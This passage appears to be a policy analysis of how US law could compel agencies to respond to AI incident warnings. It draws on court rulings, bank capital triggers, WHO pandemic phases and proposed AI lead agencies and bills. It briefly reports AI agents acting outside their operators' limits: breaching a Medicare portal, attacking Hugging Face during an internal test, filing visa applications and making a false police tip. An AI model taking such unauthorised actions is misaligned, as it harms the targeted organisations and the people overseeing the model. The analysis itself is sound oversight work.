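In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against states that were using drugs it had never approved for executions, and the FDA refused. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and money, that it coerces nobody by declining to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. An AI agency that read a warning and decided not to pursue the developer would start with the same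 presumption in its favor.

Congress can remove the protection by writing the law differently. The Court contrasted the FDA's statute, which "authorized" the agency to investigate, with a law on union elections, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause. The Court had earlier allowed a union member to challenge the Secretary's refusal to sue under that law.

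Even the word "shall" does not always create a duty that a court can enforce. The Bureau of Land Management had to keep certain land in Utah suitable for later protection as wilderness, and a conservation group sued because the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court unanimously rejected the claim. A judge can compel an agency only to take a "discrete" action that the law requires, and the bureau could choose how to meet its goal. The Court contrasted this with a 1996 law that required the Federal Communications Commission to write certain regulations within six months. A judge could have ordered the commission to issue them but could not have dictated their content.

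A law requiring an AI agency to protect the public from uncontrolled agents would probably fail this test, but one requiring it to answer every report within 30 days would pass, although the agency could still decline to act.

The Federal Reserve's duty to prohibit abusive mortgages had no deadline, and it would probably have failed the test too. The FDA was in a similar position after it proposed in 1977 to withdraw approval for some uses of antibiotics in animal feed. It did not hold the hearings, and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld its decision not to proceed. A Harvard Law Review comment on that case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, noted that the Supreme Court has never given judges complete guidance on how to review agency inaction.

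In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court considered an agency's reasons for refusing to regulate. Massachusetts and others had challenged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act required limits on any pollutant that, in the agency's judgement, endangered public health or welfare. The EPA argued that voluntary programmes were already working, that regulation might weaken the president's position in talks with developing countries, and that a piecemeal approach was inefficient. The Court ruled by five votes to four that these reasons were irrelevant to whether the gases were dangerous, which was the question the Act required the EPA to answer. Uncertainty would excuse the agency only if it was too great to allow a reasoned judgement, and the agency would then have to say so.

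This ruling gives comply or explain some force. If a law required an AI agency to decide whether a report showed a risk of serious harm, the agency could not refuse to act on the grounds that regulation would help Chinese competitors. It could still refuse on the grounds that the risk was small, since judges defer heavily to agencies when reviewing such refusals. The Court did not order the EPA to find that the gases were dangerous.

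Lawsuits are also a slow way to enforce a reply to a warning. Campaigners petitioned the EPA in 1999, and the agency made its finding in December 2009. A person who sues must also show an injury. Massachusetts was already losing coastline to the sea, but four justices still thought its claim too speculative, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Someone who warns of an AI accident that has not happened would find it even harder to show an injury. An organisation whose website an agent had entered would find it easier, but in most cases congressional committees and auditors would have to enforce the duty.

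### Prompt corrective action

Bank supervisors have had a strong duty to respond since the early 1990s. During the savings and loan crisis, they had often let failing banks stay open while losses grew. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Supervision* that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. It called for a "tripwire system" that would force them to act on specific unsafe practices.

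Congress passed a tripwire law the same year but tied the compulsory steps to capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. The law, called prompt corrective action, requires regulators to put every bank in one of five categories. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the capital ratios then in force, some of which regulators have since raised.

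| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital to average total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

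Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and risk weighting gives safer assets less weight. A bank has to pass all three tests to be adequately capitalised. A bank with total capital of 9% and tier 1 capital of 6% of risk-weighted assets would be undercapitalised if its tier 1 capital was 3.5% of total assets.

The steps become harsher as capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Regulators can require a weak bank to dismiss managers, and they generally must close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

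The process was largely untested until the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 cost the deposit insurance fund money, which the law was meant to prevent or minimise. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process, with a median loss of 29.1%. When GAO allowed for differences in the banks' condition, the process seemed to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, which was too little to rule out chance.

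The triggers came late because they relied on capital, and borrowers stop paying before a bank records the loss that reduces its capital. At the end of 2007, the banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, had 3.18% of their assets in bad loans and repossessed property, compared with 1% at similar healthy banks. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters, and 40% of the banks in the process were already below the first trigger when they entered it.

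Supervisors usually knew about the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median bank had been on one for 631 days. But supervisors were free to decide what to do about a bank on the list, and their duty to act began only with information that came late. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days.

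GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. In GAO's own statistical model, an unusually high level of bad loans (one standard deviation above the average) raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. That is a large increase, but about twelve out of thirteen such banks would still survive the year, so it would make sense to inspect them all but not to close them all.

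After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, GAO told Congress that regulators had considered extra triggers but had not added them. Both banks had strong capital measures in 2022. GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring triggers other than capital.

The 1991 law still did some good. Regulators told GAO that it helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to leave them open, that the 90-day period gave buyers time to inspect a bank and bid more for it, and that banks held extra capital to avoid the triggers. They also said the process was not designed for such a steep downturn. A joint review by three inspectors general, published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had applied the process appropriately but that it was limited by its reliance on capital.

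The government also used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks, because it feared their failure would harm the rest of the system. An AI law might face the same problem if the government came to depend on the few companies the triggers were meant to restrain.

### WHO's pandemic phases in 2009

In 2009 WHO had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics. Phase 4 meant a new virus was spreading between people well enough to cause outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's regions, and phase 6 meant they had also begun in another region. The phases did not depend on how ill the virus made people.

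A new H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States that spring. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on 11 June. When she announced phase 6, Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days. But several governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6, so the announcement committed them to vaccine purchases planned for a much worse disease than swine flu. France ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them the following January. Fewer than one in ten people there took the vaccine.

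At the request of WHO's member states, Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired an independent review. In 2011 his committee found no evidence for some critics' claim that drug companies had improperly influenced WHO's decisions. It did fault WHO for lacking a consistent, measurable way to describe severity and for a needlessly complex phase structure, and it recommended better measures of severity and simpler phases. In 2013 WHO dropped the six phases and advised countries to base their measures on their own assessment of the risk.

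The governments that bought too much vaccine had reason to order early. The first reports from Mexico suggested that the virus might be very deadly, and a vaccine takes months to make. A government that waited until it was sure of the severity might have received its doses after the worst had passed. In April, officials could count the countries with outbreaks, but they could not yet measure how many infected people would die. Their mistake was to tie large, firm orders to the virus's spread, which they could measure first. A contract that reserved factory space at phase 6 and set the size of the order later would have kept most of the head start for less money.

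Capital ratios were accurate but late, while the pandemic phases were early but measured the wrong thing. A law can deal with both problems by matching the response to the quality of the evidence. Early, uncertain measures should trigger small steps that are easy to reverse, and drastic steps, like closing a bank, should require evidence that is hard to mistake.

### Two possible AI triggers

Congress could base the trigger on capability, for example by testing whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. A developer can run this test before it releases the model, so the trigger could give an early warning. But the warning could come late if the company had already used the model internally for months. The trigger could also go off when it shouldn't, for much the same reason as phase 6. A model that only a few vetted security teams can use gets the same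 score as one that anybody can download, although the second is far more dangerous.

Triggers create worse incentives for AI developers than for banks. A bank can avoid a capital trigger by raising more capital, which makes it safer, but a developer could avoid a capability trigger by testing less thoroughly. The trigger would therefore need outside testers, or at least a fixed test that the developer could not weaken.

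A moderate response would fit this trigger best. For example, CSET's Woodside suggested that Congress could require a developer to offer a model with sophisticated hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical infrastructure. If the test overstated the model's abilities, the public would get the model a little later than necessary. He also suggested giving the government authority, perhaps for a limited time, to halt a dangerous system. Halting a system should require more than one test score.

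A trigger based on a count of incidents looks simpler, but the cases of 2026 show that it would be late. Congress could require an inspection of the main developers after, say, three incidents in which agents had acted outside their operators' control. The count reached three on 11 July if the first three incidents were an application for an American visa in May, the Medicare breach in June and the Hugging Face attack that began that day. But outside bodies had learned of only two incidents by the end of September. They learned of a third on 7 October, when Philadelphia's police heard about the false tip, so the inspection would have been triggered 88 days late.

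A half-finished visa form would also count the same as the attack on Hugging Face, and the total would rise whenever a company searched its old records more carefully. Anthropic found the visa forms and the police tip because it went looking for them. A rule that triggered an inspection after every third discovery would give other companies a reason not to look.

Congress could weight incidents by how far the agent got and what it could have reached, and count time from when the event happened. But an inspector would usually learn more from a single serious case than from a total, and a duty to answer each report would apply before there was a third.

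### A draft duty, applied to the Medicare case

One sentence could combine what the courts will enforce with the lesson about cheap early steps:

> Within two days of receiving a report that an AI system has acted outside its operator's limits, the agency must notify every organisation whose systems the report identifies. Within seven days of receiving the report, it must find in writing whether the conduct shows a risk of serious harm, and must order a response, refer the matter to a body that can order one, or give its reasons for doing neither.

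The notice, the finding and the response are separate acts with deadlines, so an American judge could order an agency that missed one to act. The agency could not delay its duty by delaying the finding, as the Federal Reserve did. The reasons it gave would have to concern the risk, and if it could not yet judge the risk, it would have to say so and explain why.

Australia had no such agency in September 2026. If it had, and OpenAI had sent its email there on 10 September, the finding would have been due on 17 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, so the duty would have saved about two days. The finding would probably have been provisional, because OpenAI had not yet briefed officials. The main benefit would have been to require someone to assess the agent's behaviour as well as the security flaw in the portal.

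An American agency could have made more difference if developers had also had to report to it. The seven-day rule in Nathaniel Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to report by 19 August. The draft duty would then have required a warning to Australia by 21 August, 20 days before OpenAI's email, and a written finding by 26 August. The agency could have used that finding to ask every other developer to search its records for similar break-ins. Anthropic had already started such a search, so the request would have added little there.

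But 21 August was still 64 days after the agent entered the portal, and a duty to respond cannot start until the recipient has a warning. The duty would not guarantee a useful answer either. The portal held only aggregate figures, so the agency could have found no risk of serious harm and closed the file on 26 August, and a court would probably have accepted its reasons.

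## A lead agency

A legal duty to answer a warning within a week does little good if the responsible agency cannot judge the warning or act on it. Several American proposals would therefore name a lead agency for AI to direct the work of other agencies. They differ on which department should house it, how much money it needs, and whether it should be able to stop a company from running a model.

### What a lead has that a recipient lacks

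Suppose a developer reports that its newest model gave a tester useful help in making a dangerous virus. An agency that only received reports would log this one and forward it, perhaps to the health department and the FBI, and each might assume the other was handling it. A lead agency would ask the health department's virologists for an assessment by a set day, ask the FBI whether anyone else had seen the model's answers, settle any disagreement between them, and tell the company what to do in the meantime.

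A lead agency needs authority over other agencies, its own experts, money it can spend immediately, and legal power to give companies orders. Congress can provide the last three by passing a law and funding it. Authority over other agencies is harder to provide because American laws usually give powers to a particular official, and one cabinet secretary cannot order another to use them. Without the president's support, a lead agency can only coordinate, by calling meetings and asking for help.

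The government can also exert power over companies without a lead agency. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its new Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. In Thomas's view, neither the developers nor, apparently, the government believed this improvised approach was working.

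### The testing centre at Commerce

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is the most common candidate for lead agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later became CAISSI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would keep testing models and writing guidance but would support the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

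The centre has expertise but little money and no power to demand access to a model. Its budget was $10 million a year in mid-2025 and $15 million by a later estimate. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so fifteen of them would use up the larger budget.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the administration make the centre the government's "interagency lead for AI risks". It also recommends enough funding for that role, regular exercises with companies, and a review after each serious incident. Companies would share information voluntarily at first, while the White House science office and the centre prepared a plan for compulsory testing and disclosure in case voluntary sharing failed.

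A weakness of the CNAS plan is that it gives related jobs to other bodies. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a new working group on AI and national security, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would keep its playbooks for responding to incidents. The Hugging Face attack was an AI risk, a national security matter and a cyberattack, so officials would have needed to know in advance who had the final say.

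The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre, called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, between four and ten times CAISI's budget. Its computing site would be secure enough to protect companies' model weights from attacks by foreign governments. The site would need only a few hundred advanced chips but would take a long time to build.

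The director of CAISI+ would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of senior National Security Council officials, and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings". These powers would help the director get attention, but Richard Clarke had similar access before the attacks of September 2001 and still had to persuade other people to act. The plan calls for the White House to study whether the centre should be able to compel companies to hand over records or models.

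The staffing estimate may also be too low. Eighty engineers at Thomas's market rate would cost $80 million a year, more than the low end of the whole operating budget. The Federation hopes to pay less by using special federal hiring rules and bonuses.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law. H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026), apparently the same bill, would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. Until such a law passes, the centre rests on a secretary's decision, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* pointed out, and a later secretary could reverse that decision.

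### An order to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would give Commerce much stronger powers. A new under secretary for AI security would write safety rules for developers, receive their incident reports, and license private firms to inspect the largest developers. The commerce secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

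The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives uses California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the risk must be foreseeable. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.
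2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. He can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Suppose the secretary served one on 1 March 2027 and the company asked for a hearing on 11 March. He would have 30 days, until 10 April, to decide, and the provisional order would lapse on 15 April. If he decided on the last day, he would have five days left to issue the final order. If he missed that deadline, he could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

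In those 45 days, officials would have to investigate a model they might never have seen, hold a hearing, and write a finding that could survive in court. The bill does little to provide staff who could do this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the under secretary's office exists only in a line of the definitions section. The bill authorises no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire experts, and lets it charge only limited fees. Yet the under secretary would have to issue several sets of rules within 180 days. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay specialists above the normal federal scale. According to the post, the sponsors will probably fix some of this, because they introduced the bill unfinished.

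The threshold for an order is also very high. As *Congress moves at tech pace* observes, the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. The secretary could not have issued an order over the Medicare breach that OpenAI reported, because a breach of aggregate statistics threatened nobody's life. The Hugging Face case is harder to judge, since agents that break into one platform could do $1 billion in damage at the next. To issue an order, the secretary would have to show that such damage was a foreseeable risk of that particular model.

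The bill would require a licensed inspection firm that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the warning is "for consideration" of an emergency order and sets no deadline for the secretary's decision. But the secretary would have 14 days to answer a company's request to lift an order.

One clause goes further than any other proposal in making Commerce the lead. It would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. A company could sue to block any other action taken on that ground. The clause would stop agencies from issuing conflicting orders, but if the secretary refused to act, nobody else in the government could restrict a model for that reason.

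### Homeland Security and Energy

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could respond in steps, first limiting a model's capabilities or access and then stopping it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

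Graduated orders suit uncertain warnings, because officials can start with a step they can easily undo. Homeland Security also contains CISA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which have long experience with emergencies. They have less experience testing AI models than Commerce's centre does.

The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

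Moran backs two bills that would send reports to different departments. His AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report to Commerce, and the Kill Switch Act would give them 15 days to report to Homeland Security. If both passed unchanged, developers would have to report many of the same events to both departments, and Congress would not have settled which one was in charge.

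Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose the Energy Department as the lead agency. Its laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and already do classified research. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the department would set up a compulsory testing programme. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a minimum fine of $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

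The Energy Department could find a dangerous capability before release, but the bill creates no standing system for reporting incidents afterwards. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before release is not enough without such a system. Thomas adds that the department has no tradition of regulating and would tend to treat every question as an energy question. That criticism seems too sweeping, since the department has looked after nuclear weapons for decades, but licensing commercial software would be new to it.

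| Plan | Home department | What the lead could order | Largest civil fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Commerce (CAISSI) | Nothing, at first | None | Recommendation |
| CAISI+ | Commerce | Nothing, at first | None | Recommendation |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model | $10 million per violation per day | In two House committees, with Trahan rewriting it |
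| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Limit, suspend or shut down a model | $20 million a day | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy | Hand over models for testing; no release without compliance | At least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025; not law |

The FRONTIER Act's future depends partly on its sponsors. House leaders had sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter AI laws. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu wanted a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress begins in January. He becomes House Democratic caucus chair then, which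 may put him in a better position to reintroduce the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw bipartisan support for AI safety bills but thought divided government made their timing and scope uncertain.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join FINRA and pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Under Google's plan, AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary until the process had been shown to work, and then mandatory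 for any model released in the United States. Within three days Bloomberg reported that the White House was studying a similar proposal, which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop.

The main attraction of an industry-funded body is that it could pay enough to hire experts. Thomas, who proposed a FINRA-style body in April, argues that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year but has repeatedly allowed industry-funded bodies to pay experts market salaries. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund his version, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its contribution. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. Commerce would supervise the body through an agency built around CAISI, approve its rules, and write rules itself if the body failed to respond to a request.

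Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare company-funded evaluation with credit rating before 2008, when banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. The comparison fits the account of Clayton Holdings' president, who said the rating agencies did not want the firm's figures on bad loans. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can drift towards the industry's view. They would fund safety standards with outside money and use company money only for shared testing tools.

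A private body could test models and discipline its members, but it could not direct the FBI or the health department, and foreign governments might not trust it. Google's version would test models just before release, by which time a company may have been using them internally for months. Thomas would test internal models too. The government would still need its own lead agency to respond to the results, and Thomas accepts this by giving his body a federal supervisor.

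### The case against a new agency

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry object to the idea that AI needs a powerful federal regulator. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". After the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

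The industry's best-known estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which calculated that one national standard would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also measures the benefit of overriding state laws, so it does not bear directly on whether there should be a lead agency, though such an agency could enforce a single national standard.

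A better objection is that creating a new office would cause delay. Existing agencies already have some of the powers and people needed to deal with AI, and a reorganisation would take those people away from their work just as the danger was growing. The LessWrong post on the FRONTIER Act makes a version of this argument from a pro-regulation position. It expresses doubt that a new office would do better than CAISI, even though it describes CAISI as under-resourced and notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

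The objection supports expanding CAISSI instead of starting again, but it is a weaker argument for leaving things alone. Commerce's action against Fable 5 showed that the government could stop a model with existing powers, but no agency had a duty to use them, and the companies had no published rule to help them predict what the government would do next.

### The health department in 2020

A 2003 presidential directive made the US homeland security secretary the principal official for managing domestic incidents of every kind. A 2006 law made the health secretary the leader of the federal public health and medical response to emergencies, so a severe pandemic falls under both secretaries.

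In August 2019 the health department tested the arrangement in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part, along with staff from dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought a new influenza virus, which infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The department's draft report, which the New York Times published the following March, found that federal agencies were confused about who was in charge. The laws giving the department its leading role were inadequate and partly in conflict, and the department lacked the money to lead. States struggled to request supplies because there was no well-understood way to do so.

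So the government had an accurate written warning about its own lead agency roughly two months before the first reports from Wuhan. The department that wrote the report also had to fix the problem, but it could not change the conflicting laws or approve its own funding.

The department declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020. Its secretary, Alex Azar, also chaired the White House Coronavirus Task Force until the vice-president took over in late February. A federal response plan dated 13 March still named the department as the lead. On 19 March, 48 days after the declaration, the White House gave the lead to FEMA.

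FEMA had regional offices, working relationships with emergency managers in every state, and a disaster fund of more than $40 billion, which Trump's emergency declaration of 13 March had made available for the pandemic response. It knew much less about disease. The homeland security department's inspector general later found that FEMA's system for tracking requests for protective equipment and ventilators held unreliable data. Over the summer FEMA began to pass supply work back to the health department, and in September GAO urged the two to write down who was responsible for what.

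In January 2022 GAO put the health department's leadership of public health emergencies on its high-risk list of federal activities that most need reform. It found that the department had fallen short for more than a decade in setting out clear roles for its partners, collecting consistent data, communicating clearly, accounting for its decisions and understanding what its partners could do. GAO had made 115 recommendations on the subject since 2007, and 72 were still open.

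Congress had done the easy part, naming a lead, fourteen years before COVID-19. The department also needed money, staff in the states and agreed procedures, and when it turned out to lack them the president had to change the lead in the middle of the emergency. A clearer title would not have prevented every problem, because the government's own first coronavirus tests were faulty in early 2020, a technical failure that any lead would have faced.

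The AI bills could recreate the conflict that Crimson Contagion exposed. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act as introduced, Homeland Security would have the power to shut down a dangerous model. But under the FRONTIER Act's exclusive clause, no other law authorises such an action on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to it. A developer that Homeland Security ordered to shut down a model could therefore argue in court that only Commerce had the power to issue the order. A judge might decide that the later law prevailed, but the developer would have a reason to wait for the ruling before complying.

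### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

At first, the Bureau seems a more encouraging precedent. Before 2010, Congress had divided the job of protecting borrowers among seven agencies, including the Federal Reserve, three other bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission. The reform law of July 2010 moved most of those duties to the new Bureau, which opened a year later.

Congress gave the Bureau powers and protections that the health department lacked. The Bureau could write rules for the whole market, inspect large banks and mortgage companies, and take offenders to court. It could draw up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, from the Federal Reserve each year, so it did not have to ask Congress for annual funding. A single director served a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for cause.

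Its most important mortgage rule, issued in January 2013 and effective a year later, requires lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith check that a borrower can repay, using documents that show income, debts and credit history. The rule gave lenders legal protection for "qualified mortgages", which could not let the debt grow over time, run for more than 30 years or charge high fees, and generally could not push a borrower's total debt payments above 43% of income. Loans that the government-backed buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would accept were exempt from the 43% limit. Lenders had skipped checks like these on many of the loans Clayton rejected.

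In a 2019 review, the Bureau estimated that the rule had eliminated between 63% and 70% of home-purchase loans to borrowers with high debts whose loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not buy. Some of those borrowers would have repaid. In 2020 the Bureau replaced the 43% limit with a test based on the price of the loan. Nobody can say how many defaults the rule prevented, because lenders had become much more careful after 2008 anyway.

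The Bureau also shows how long a new lead agency takes to become useful. Its main mortgage rule took effect three and a half years after Congress passed the law that created the Bureau. It had no director for its first six months of operation, and without one it could not use its new powers over nonbank lenders. On the same timetable, an AI agency that Congress created in January 2027 would have its main rule in force in mid-2030.

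Its protections then weakened. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. Trump did so on 1 February 2025, and within days the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most work and closed the headquarters. In April the Bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. It also dropped more than a dozen enforcement cases and withdrew 67 guidance documents. In July Congress cut the ceiling on its funding from 12% to 6.5%. In November the Justice Department argued that the Bureau could not lawfully draw any money while the Federal Reserve was making losses, but a federal judge rejected this at the end of the year.

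Most of the employees kept their jobs through 2025 because their union sued. Judges disagreed about how far courts could interfere, and in December 2025 the full appeals court in Washington set aside a ruling in the administration's favour and agreed to rehear the case. The repayment rule also stayed in force, because an agency must normally follow a formal process to repeal a regulation and Congress had written the basic requirement into law.

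### Capacity and durability

Of the five questions, the lead-agency bills do best on the one about orders. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would let an official stop a dangerous model. No one who now receives AI incident reports can do that under a law written for the purpose. Both bills would also require developers to report to the agency that could act. They do much less to make that agency respond. Their deadlines apply mainly to companies, and an official who did nothing about a frightening report would usually have broken no rule.

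The checks also guard more against a secretary who acts too readily than against one who fails to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a copy of each emergency order within three days and a report on the use of the power twice a year, and a court could strike down a final order. These are sensible protections, but if the secretary never issued an order, Congress would receive only the half-yearly report, and the courts would start from the presumption that they could not review his refusal.

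Capacity is the more urgent problem. The FRONTIER Act would grant strong powers to issue orders but has no budget, and CAISI+ has a budget but lacks those powers. The two could be combined by giving the bill's powers to an expanded CAISSI, funded with the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act draft would have authorised. That sum is within the Federation's estimate of the cost of running a serious centre. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Until it did, Commerce might have the legal power to suspend a model at once but too few people to write, within 45 days, the finding needed to keep the suspension in force.

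None of the designs would be safe from a hostile president. Thomas notes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so putting an AI regulator outside the cabinet no longer protects it. He argues that a private body would regain some independence if no one but its own board could remove board members. But the constitutional doctrine he cites requires a federal supervisor, and his design gives that supervisor power over the body's rules and budget, so a president who wanted weak rules could work through the supervisor.

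The Bureau's experience suggests a more modest protection, which is to write specific duties into the law. In April 2025 an appeals court allowed it to dismiss only employees it did not need for the duties Congress had set in law, and the dispute since then has largely been about what those duties require. If a law required an AI lead agency to answer every incident report in writing within seven days, its staff could argue in court that the agency had to keep enough engineers to write the answers. They would have little basis for such an argument if the law told the agency only to reduce catastrophic risk.

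## A council of regulators

Suppose an AI agent finds a flaw in software that one cloud company runs for banks, hospitals and electricity suppliers. Bank regulators would look at payments, the health department at hospitals and the Energy Department at the grid, and each might decide that the risk in its own area was manageable. None of them would be responsible for noticing that all three could fail on the same day. A lead agency might notice, if its staff knew enough about banking, medicine and power. Alternatively, the heads of the existing agencies could meet regularly.

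### How a council differs from a lead agency

A stability council is a standing body of agency heads that watches for dangers that cross their separate remits. The members continue to run their own agencies and share their agencies' information with the council. Together they can publish a warning or recommend that one of them act. The council usually has no power to give orders, so each member decides how to respond to its advice.

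When agencies disagree, a council has to vote, compromise or drop the subject, whereas a lead agency can press for a decision in its own name, and the public knows whom to blame for it. But a council costs little and needs no transfer of powers. The Super Intelligence Force works much like a council, since its leaders come from separate agencies, but no statute sets its membership, voting rules or duties.

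### A weekly council on AI risks

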